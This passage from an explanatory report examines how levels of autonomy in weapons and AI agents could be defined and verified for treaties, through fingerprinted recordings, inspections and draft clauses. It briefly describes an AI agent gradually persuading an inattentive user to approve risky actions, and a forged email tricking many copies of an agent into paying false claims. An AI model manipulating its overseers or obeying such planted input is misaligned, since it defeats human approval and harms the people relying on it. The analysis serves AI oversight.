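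Although the fingerprints would be unreadable, a thief could learn from the times stored in the archive how often each console had fired. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) suggests sending fingerprints in daily or weekly bundles to conceal how many devices are in use. If the bundles also hid the individual times, the organisation could no longer spot the console that issued 240 orders in an hour.

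Delaying disclosure protects tactics better than it protects equipment. A unit's position is worthless to an enemy a year later, but the same camera may stay in service for 20 years. Harack and colleagues warn that an adversary could use nearly any detail of a weapon's design to develop countermeasures, and they are unsure whether states would tolerate disclosure even years afterwards. They find that the logging itself needs no speculative technology, but there is not yet a way to evaluate the logs without exposing secrets.

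Ideally, a computer would examine the recording and report only whether the attack complied with the rules. But its software would have to apply the law of war to a video, which is far harder than comparing two fingerprints. Human assessors could make the judgment, but they would remember what they saw and could disclose it. Harack and colleagues think the most extreme arrangement they consider, having assessors live and work in isolated facilities for years, would be unworkable in most cases.

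A state might also refuse to hand over a recording. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that a treaty can make refusal itself a violation. This would put pressure on a state that was hiding a violation, but also on one that had obeyed the rules and only wanted to keep its camera's capabilities secret.

### What outsiders can observe

Without access to the recordings, other states and investigators would have to rely on what they could see for themselves:

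| Evidence | What it can suggest | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | A drone with no means of receiving commands probably acted alone | Whether anyone used the receiver on a drone that has one |
| Data links | The operator and weapon were in contact | Whether the operator approved, could veto or only watched |
| Staffing | There were too few operators to judge every target | Whether people chose the targets before launch |
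| Tempo | The weapon reacted faster than a person could | Whether a slower weapon waited for approval or for a veto to expire |
| Logs | Someone gave an order before the weapon fired | Whether that person understood, had time or could refuse |

If states banned every armed vehicle without a crew, inspectors could verify compliance from the hardware, by looking for guns and bomb bays. But around 40 countries already own armed drones, and Altmann doesn't expect them to give these up soon.

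Kallenborn (2025), in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, recommends examining drones that have crashed or been shot down. Many are available, since Russia and Ukraine have each built more than a million drones and lose them in large numbers. Wreckage may contain flight logs and images, although investigators usually learn less from sophisticated military models than from commercial ones. Kallenborn also argues that the absence of a specialised AI chip would be strong evidence that a drone can't act autonomously. This claim is too strong, because the Phalanx gun was selecting and firing at targets in 1980, long before such chips existed.

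Staffing and tempo are most useful together. Suppose 300 drones each attack a different moving target within one minute, and a person needs 15 seconds to judge a target. Judging them all would take 75 operators working for the whole minute. Ten operators could judge at most 40. The same calculation would be much less useful for 300 buildings, because people could have chosen them and programmed the routes the day before.

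Most of these signs can make autonomy look likely, but only the logs come close to showing that a person approved. The other signs are more useful for deciding which logs to request. In 2021, a United Nations report alleged that a Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone had "hunted down and remotely engaged" retreating soldiers in Libya. Kallenborn notes that the head of Turkey's defence industry agency denied that the drone had been used this way. Fingerprinted recordings could have helped settle the matter, if the force that launched the drone had kept any.

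### When anyone can build another scaffold

General-purpose models make it harder to verify a level of automation by inspection. The level depends largely on the scaffold, and someone can change the level after the inspectors leave, as the programmer did by switching the coding agent's mode with two keys. For weapons, Harack and colleagues call this the "software update problem".

CSET's *AI Verification* describes one possible remedy, which is to fingerprint the approved software so that inspectors can detect later changes. This would work better for a missile whose software seldom changes than for an agent updated every week, because even a harmless security fix would change the fingerprint. The fingerprint would also have to cover the settings, because the same program can run in different permission modes.

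Downloadable models add a further difficulty because anyone can copy their weights, the numbers a model learns in training, and run them with a different scaffold. An inspector might confirm that the software at an army's headquarters requires an officer's approval before every action, while another unit runs the same model with no approval step. The weights would have the same fingerprint in both places, so inspecting the headquarters would not show whether the other unit's software requires approval.

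Counting chips would not help much either, because a staff that uses a downloaded model to rank a few dozen targets a day might need only a handful of machines. Baker and colleagues concentrate on activities that use thousands of advanced chips for months, and say their methods do not necessarily cover small-scale use of a powerful model. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of hardware methods for verifying AI agreements, leaves out consumer graphics chips and ordinary processors.

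Gubrud and Altmann's scheme avoids much of this problem because inspectors check the weapon, not the model. A glass box on a drone records the same way whichever model proposed the target, so inspectors don't have to find every copy of the model. But the recording would show only the ranked list on the operator's screen, not the reports that the model left out. Inspectors could examine those only if the state also preserved everything the model received.

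A purely digital action has no launcher that inspectors could attach a box to. *I-HITL* (2026) proposes a publicly verifiable proof that ties a person's approval to one exact message. A bank could require such a proof before letting an agent transfer money, but the victim of a cyberattack cannot make the attacker provide one.

### What is feasible now

Most recent research on verifying AI agreements concerns data centres. Harack and colleagues rate the verifiability of rules on AI-enabled weapons as "very limited" today and only "limited" after five years of serious effort. They expect states to be able to verify rules on data-centre computations within those five years, though not today. A crash programme might cover a few important data centres in about a year.

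Some simpler methods are already available. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection of data centres as "currently deployable", although it is labour-intensive and can't be continuous. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes ready to implement and staff interviews relatively simple, but are unsure how well either would work. These methods may reveal more about human control than much of the hardware does. For example, a former drone operator can describe whether anyone had time to think or ever refused an order, and a fingerprint can't show either.

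States can also learn from tests with commercial AI. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes a demonstration by the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic. The participants could inspect the code for a test and then run it on private data from several organisations without revealing the data to each other. Harack thinks the underlying technology is probably good enough for commercial models, but would not rely on it to protect state secrets from a great power.

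*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) applies an idea much like Gubrud and Altmann's to a whole data centre. Devices on the centre's outside connections would fingerprint all the data going in and out, while the operator kept the data and later produced selected parts. If 0.1% of the records were false, checking 3,200 at random would give a 96% chance of detecting it. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months. The system would help establish what the computers had done, but not whether a person had made the decisions. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes building comparable safeguards into military drones as "still quite speculative".

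Chinese and Western researchers have begun to work on the subject together. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song et al., November 2026) examines the possibilities and limits of cooperation between the two countries.

Governments could try Gubrud and Altmann's scheme before they agree on a treaty. Altmann suggests that a trusted intermediary could hold the fingerprints and confirm, when asked, that a recording is authentic. A state accused of letting a drone choose targets could then publish the recording as evidence that a person gave the order. It would not need to agree with its rivals on a definition of autonomy first, but it would have to decide that answering the accusation was worth showing them what its cameras can see.

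## What the cases have in common and where they differ

A ban that names a level of autonomy leaves four questions open: what the level measures, who assigns it and on what evidence, where the threshold is, and whether systems that cross it are more dangerous. The table compares the nine cases on each question.

| Case | What it rates or regulates | Who decides, and on what evidence | Where the line falls | Does crossing it mean more danger? |
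|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels | A single decision | The engineer, from the design | Nowhere, though approval turns into veto between levels 5 and 6 | Often, if the automation fails, but most of the evidence comes from students |
| SAE driving levels | A driving feature | The carmaker, from its own design intent | California requires a permit from Level 3 | Not reliably, because the level doesn't measure how well the car drives |
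| Ships and aircraft | A ship's functions in each phase of a voyage; an AI system in an aircraft | The owner or manufacturer proposes, and an authority reviews the evidence | Ships need a responsible master in every mode; the aircraft guidance stops before Level 3 | For aircraft, it depends partly on how bad a failure would be |
| Sharkey's levels and the Geneva text | The person's part in an attack; what a weapon is capable of | Each state, for its own weapons | Sharkey rejects mere approval of a proposed target; the Geneva text starts where a weapon can attack without intervention | It depends heavily on the target, the place and the duration |
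| "Fully autonomous weapons" in contracts | A weapon that uses the model | The customer, because the supplier can't see the use | Where humans are out of the loop "entirely", which leaves vetoes unclear | Yes, in Anthropic's view, while models remain unreliable |
| US–China statements | In 2024, the decision to use nuclear weapons | Each government, with no outside check | Human control, without a specified act | Yes, but a false warning is dangerous even if a person decides |
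| Levels for AI agents | An agent, its code or its permissions | Developers, customers or outside researchers | Schemes differ; one group would rule out the top level | Not always, since some highly autonomous tasks are almost harmless |
| AI that builds AI | Approval, research ability, waiting time or text prediction | Mostly the AI companies | Each proposal draws a different line | Possibly over many steps, but not at any single one |
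| Records of human orders | One attack | Inspectors, from fingerprinted recordings | A human order before the weapon fires | Unclear, because a person can give an order carelessly |

Outsiders check a system's automation rating mainly where they can withhold permission to use it. An aviation authority or a ship's flag state can keep a system out of service until it has seen the test results. Nobody has that power over a foreign army, so states mostly rate their own military systems. California's regulator has the power, but its permit rule depends on the automation level the carmaker assigns.

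That rule is also unusual because it uses a number. The IMO dropped its numbered degrees when it wrote a code for autonomous ships. The Geneva text, the American weapons directive and the 2024 sentence on nuclear weapons all name a function instead of a level. EASA kept its levels for aircraft but uses them to set duties, not to ban anything.

The same level number also means different things in different fields. At SAE Level 3, a car drives itself while the driver looks away. A weapon at Sharkey's level 3 can't attack until a person approves, and an agent at level 3 in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* does most of the work but consults its user along the way. A treaty on "AI systems at level 3 or above" would forbid very different things depending on which scale its drafters meant.

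The cases also differ in how long a rating stays accurate. A ship will probably have the same controls a month after its inspection, while a coding agent or a drone can change its level of automation within seconds. A certificate is therefore much more useful for a ship. Rules for an agent or a drone have to apply at the moment it acts.

### What a level leaves out

Danger does not simply rise with the level of automation in any of the nine cases, and a rough formula helps explain why. A system's expected annual harm is about the number of actions it takes, times the share that are mistakes, times the share of those mistakes that nobody stops, times the average harm from each unstopped mistake. The level mainly affects how many mistakes people stop, and the other three factors can vary enormously while the level stays the same.

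Consider a spam filter that deletes junk mail without telling anyone, and a computer that advises a president whether to launch nuclear weapons. On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, the filter is at level 10 and the adviser at level 4. The figures below are imaginary:

| | Spam filter | Launch adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Level | 10 | 4 |
| Actions a year | 73,000 (200 a day) | 1 |
| Share that are mistakes | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
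| Share of mistakes that nobody stops | All | 1 in 10 |
| Unstopped mistakes a year | 73 | 0.0001 |
| Harm from each | One lost message | 10 million deaths |
| Expected harm a year | 73 lost messages | 1,000 deaths |

Although the adviser causes a disaster only once in 10,000 years on average, it is far more dangerous than the filter. A ban at level 6 would forbid the filter and allow the adviser.

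The yearly average also doesn't show that all the deaths would come at once and nobody could reverse them. Most of the filter's mistakes would be easy to reverse if it kept deleted messages for 30 days. This would make the filter much safer without changing its level of automation, because it would still decide alone what to delete.

The same machine can also need different rules in different places, even though its level of automation stays the same. The ICRC warns that police forces might adopt autonomous weapons that armies had developed to attack people. Human rights law allows the police to use force only when absolutely necessary and as a last resort, a much stricter standard than soldiers face in battle.

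**Speed** determines how many mistakes an agent makes before anyone can react. Suppose two agents start making the same wrong change to customer records, and a person notices after ten minutes. An agent that makes one change a minute has damaged ten records, while one that makes 100 a second has damaged 60,000. A person can stop either agent at any time, so both can be at the same level of automation.

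Numbers matter in a similar way. Suppose a company's agent handles customer complaints, paying small refunds by itself and asking a person to approve large ones. Each day it requests two approvals and pays 50 small refunds. One in 1,000 of the small refunds is a mistake, so the agent makes a mistake about every 20 days.

If the company runs ten thousand copies, each copy is at the same level as before. Together they make 500 mistakes and request 20,000 approvals a day. If a proper check takes two minutes, the company needs about 83 people checking for eight hours a day. If one person did all the checking, every large refund would still have "human approval", but the approval would be a formality.

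The copies would also tend to fail together because they run the same model, whereas ten thousand human clerks wouldn't all make the same mistake. A forged email that tricks one copy into paying a false claim will probably trick most of the others, and a fraudster can send it to all of them within the hour.

The levels of individual agents can't simply be added up to describe the group either. Feng and colleagues point out that if every agent in a system were at the top level, the agents might communicate so little that people would find the system hard to steer or audit. If every agent were at the lowest level, they would all wait for someone to assign them a task.

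A level also doesn't measure how well the system does its job. Small errors can compound over a long task if no user intervenes. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and one wrong step spoils the result, it will complete a 100-step job correctly only about 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, the figure is about 90%.

More ability doesn't always make a system safer, though. Feng and colleagues worry that an agent whose aims conflict with its user's could gradually persuade an inattentive user to approve risky actions. The level where the user is an "approver" could include both this agent and one too clumsy to persuade anyone.

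### Schemes that rate several things at once

One response to these gaps is to add more scales. In 2003, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology brought together people from more than 20 government organisations to work out how to measure the autonomy of unmanned vehicles. *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework* (Huang, Messina and Albus, 2007) presents the results after 17 workshops.

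The group had begun with "levels of autonomy" but renamed its central idea "contextual autonomous capability". A washing machine illustrates why independence from people was not enough. It needs nobody during a wash, but engineers wouldn't call it highly autonomous. ALFUS therefore rates three things:

- Human independence, or how much the system does without people.
- Mission complexity, which includes time limits, teamwork and the need to plan.
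- Environmental complexity, which includes terrain, weather and obstacles.

To rate a mission, engineers break it into small tasks, score each task on several measures, and average the scores upwards into one for the whole mission. They can weight some measures more heavily than others. In one example, a task with scores of 6 and 8 and weights of 1 and 1.2 is rated (6 × 1 + 8 × 1.2) ÷ 2 = 7.8. An ordinary weighted average would divide by the sum of the weights, 2.2, and give about 7.1. The difference may not matter much to an engineer comparing two robots, but a treaty with a threshold of 7.5 would forbid the robot under the first method and permit it under the second.

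Reducing the three ratings to a single number brings back the original problem. Huang and colleagues give three combinations that all add up to 15:

| | Mission complexity | Environmental complexity | Human independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Simple job, little human help | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| Hard job, easy surroundings | 7 | 2 | 6 |

The group generally considered a single number too simple, but whether the total would be useful remained an open question. A ban on systems rated 8 or higher for human independence would cover only the system with the simplest job.

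Drafters could keep the ratings separate and set a threshold of 7 on each, but they would have to decide how to combine the ratings. If a ban applied only to systems that reached all three thresholds, an army could avoid it by sending an armed robot into open desert, where the environment is simple. If reaching any one threshold were enough, the ban would also cover the washing machine. Drafters would face the same choice if they used the four separate scores that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give AI agents.

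Another problem with the scale for human independence is that one of its measures is the share of a mission during which people interact with the system. This measure gives little weight to a brief approval of an attack, even though that approval matters most to a treaty. Suppose a drone flies for ten hours and an officer spends 30 seconds approving its only attack. If nobody else interacts with the drone, people are involved for less than 0.1% of the mission, which puts the drone near level 10. However, the framework's description of level 4 includes a human who approves decisions.

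Huang and colleagues acknowledged that they had not settled how to choose the weights, or whether a rating should describe a whole mission or one moment in it. Their definition of an unmanned system excludes missiles, rockets and artillery, which would be a large gap in a weapons treaty.

They did usefully suggest that risk grows with the gap between what a mission requires and what the system can do. This would help an engineer decide whether a robot is ready to work in a collapsed building. It wouldn't help identify a weapon that is dangerous because it works, since a drone that is very good at hunting civilians has no such gap.

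*An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Scharre and Horowitz, 2015) also describes autonomy in three dimensions but doesn't try to score them. It cites the Defense Science Board's advice to drop levels, and separates three ideas that people often mix together: the relationship between the person and the machine, the machine's complexity, and the type of decision it makes. Paul Scharre had led the group that wrote the original US directive on autonomous weapons in 2012, according to the introduction to his *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023).

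Scharre and Horowitz compare a mine with a toaster. Both are simple mechanical devices, and humans are out of the loop once either is switched on. Only the difference in function explains why the mine is deadly. They conclude that it is meaningless to call a machine autonomous without specifying the task. Two months later, Scharre presented the three dimensions of autonomy at the United Nations weapons talks, in CNAS's *Presentation at the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2015). *Mapping development autonomy in weapon systems*, from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, also treats autonomy as three-dimensional.

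This approach is more helpful to a treaty drafter than ALFUS because it provides separate questions and requires no arithmetic. It also gives drafters a reason to leave the machine's complexity out of the definition, since Scharre and Horowitz found no clear boundaries between "automatic", "automated" and "autonomous" machines. A ban that applied only to the most complex kind would lead to disputes over whether each new weapon qualified, and it would exempt simple weapons such as mines.

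Their advice about scope is more debatable. They thought a definition covering large numbers of existing weapons was almost certainly wrong, because autonomous weapons generally didn't exist yet. At least 30 countries already had defences that could fire without waiting for approval while a person supervised, which is a good reason not to ban everything such a definition covers. But a treaty can define a broad class of weapons and forbid only some of them, as the Geneva text does.

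An article in the aviation trade publication eVTOL News argues that autonomy in any one task has no degrees, because either a machine performs the task autonomously or somebody supervises it. This is nearly right for a prohibition, which must either apply or not apply. But a person who must approve each attack and a person who can only veto it are both supervising, so a drafter who has named the task must also specify what the person has to do.

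### Where levels work best

People who design new scales still use older ones to explain them. *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) defines five levels for software development and matches them to ranges on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, so an engineer who knows that scale can tell roughly what each new level means.

Shared categories can also help in politics. Popular Science's *Think Tank Publishes Report On Tanks That Think*, an article about Scharre and Horowitz's paper, points out that such categories allow defence planners, lawmakers and human rights groups to treat different types of weapon differently. Negotiators may still agree about weapons that nobody can stop, even if they can't agree about "autonomy" in general.

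Shared terms are useful only if people define them the same way. *Defining AI Agents* describes two schemes that use "consultant" in opposite ways. In one, the AI is the consultant at level 2 and helps only when a person calls on it. In the other, by Feng and colleagues, the user is the consultant at level 3 and the agent takes the lead. A contract that allowed agents "up to the consultant level" could therefore permit only a tool that waits for questions, or it could permit an agent that plans and runs a whole project. Lawyers can easily fix this by copying the definitions into an annex.

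Levels suit duties that increase by degrees especially well. Suppose a city uses software to handle claims for housing benefit. If the program suggests a decision to a clerk, the city could require a simple log. If the program decides unless the clerk objects, the city could also require a minimum time for objections and a yearly audit. If the program decides alone, the city could add a right of appeal to a person within a week. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, which also ties stricter controls to higher levels, cites the SAE levels as evidence that a scale can serve as a basis for regulation.

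A level of automation can be the basis for a ban if the machine has one function and works in a known setting. Suppose a hospital wants to stop morphine pumps from raising a patient's dose without a nurse's approval. It could forbid pumps at level 3 or above on a four-level scale (1. suggest, 2. ask first, 3. act unless stopped, 4. act alone). An inspector could test a pump by creating the conditions for a higher dose and checking whether the dose rose without anyone pressing the approval button. If later evidence showed that letting nurses veto an increase was safe enough, the hospital would only have to raise the threshold to level 4.

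This works because the pump does one job, the hospital controls its settings, and the inspector can examine it at any time. An army's targeting software usually has several functions and settings, and the army is especially reluctant to let in the people who most want to inspect it.

### Three drafts of one clause

The sample clause forbade parties from operating an AI system "at level N or above for function F". The three versions below apply this to attacks in war. They are illustrations rather than finished treaty language, and their figures are placeholders. The "annex" would contain the ten levels as Parasuraman and colleagues published them in 2000.

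The shortest version uses a level alone:

> No party shall operate an AI system at level 6 or above on the scale in the annex.

The next adds a function:

> No party shall operate an AI system at level 6 or above on the scale in the annex for selecting or attacking targets.

The longest version drops the level and describes what a person must do:

> No party shall attack a target that an AI system has selected, alone or together with other systems, unless a person has examined the evidence for at least 60 seconds and approved that target. The attack must take place within 10 minutes of the approval and within one kilometre of the target's position when it was approved. Each approval covers one target, and no person may approve more than 20 targets an hour.

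The level-only draft is unusable even without testing, because it would forbid spam filters and robotaxis. Comparing it with the other drafts still shows how much difference each addition makes.

| Test | Level alone | Level and function | Function, human act and limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| An officer approves targets without thinking | Allows it | Allows it | Makes it harder |
| Several systems share the task | Depends on what counts as one system | Depends on which system "selects" | Covers the attack |
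| A state declares too low a level | Rivals must disprove the rating | Rivals must disprove the rating | No level to declare, but the state can lie about the approval |
| Someone changes a setting after an inspection | Forbids the new mode, but nobody may notice | Forbids the new mode, but nobody may notice | Forbids the first unapproved attack, which a recording could reveal |

Suppose one officer approves 240 targets in an hour, or one every 15 seconds. Both drafts that rely on a level allow this because the system is at level 5. Under the longest draft, the army would need at least 12 officers to approve that many targets in an hour, and each would have an average of three minutes per target. An officer could still look at the screen for 60 seconds and approve the target without thinking about it, but nobody could blame a bad decision on having only 15 seconds to make it.

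Splitting the task among several systems creates a different problem. If an army uses separate programs to find vehicles, rank them and steer the drone, it could argue under the draft that specifies a level and a function that the programs only search, sort and follow a list, so none selects targets. The longest draft makes this argument harder because it regulates the attack, which a person must have approved no matter which program picked out the vehicle.

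The words "together with other systems" resemble the Geneva phrase "operating together", whose uncertain boundaries Sari criticised in EJIL: Talk!. That uncertainty matters less in this draft, because an army doesn't need to know which systems count as part of the weapon to know whether a person approved the target.

The army might instead claim that a person had selected the targets by ordering the destruction of every vehicle in a valley. To prevent this, drafters would have to define "selected". They could borrow from the December 2025 text of the GGE on LAWS, under which a weapon still counts as autonomous if a person has only set the parameters of its targets. An officer who chose a valley and a type of vehicle would then have only set parameters, so the approval rule would apply to each vehicle.

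A false declaration is harder to deal with. Suppose a state declares its missile battery level 5, although it fires when a 20-second countdown runs out. Under the drafts that rely on levels, rival states would have to show how the battery works, and its owner could reply that the countdown is only a training mode. Under the longest draft, the owner would have to claim that an officer had approved a particular target at a particular time, which a fingerprinted recording could contradict. Without such a recording, the longest draft would be almost as hard to enforce as the shorter ones.

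An inspector may also see the battery in approval mode on Monday and not know that its crew switched it to veto mode on Tuesday. The December 2025 text included a partial remedy, a request that states review any modification that significantly affects how a weapon identifies, selects or engages targets. But switching to a mode the battery already had may not count as a modification. It would be safer to require a review of every mode before use and a record of every switch.

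The main drawback of the longest draft is that a delegation could object to any of its five figures. The 60-second minimum would also make it impossible to defend a ship against a missile that arrives in 40 seconds. Drafters would need an exception for such defences, with its own limits. For example, it might cover only incoming projectiles, only near the ship, and only while a person can switch the system off.

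Fixed limits can also be too loose for a particular attack. A target may move from an empty road to a crowded market less than a kilometre away. The ICRC supports a more general rule in the Geneva text, which forbids the use of these weapons when their effects can't be anticipated and limited as the law of war requires. That rule can be applied to the circumstances of each attack, but compliance is harder to check than with a limit on distance or time. A treaty could include both, so that meeting the numerical limits would not excuse an attack whose effects nobody could predict.

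The limits would need different units for other kinds of AI. For an agent that can delete databases, the function is deletion, and the "area" is the list of computers it can reach. The limit on the number of deletions would have to cover all copies of the agent together. Otherwise, a company allowed 20 deletions an hour per agent could make 200,000 an hour by running 10,000 agents.
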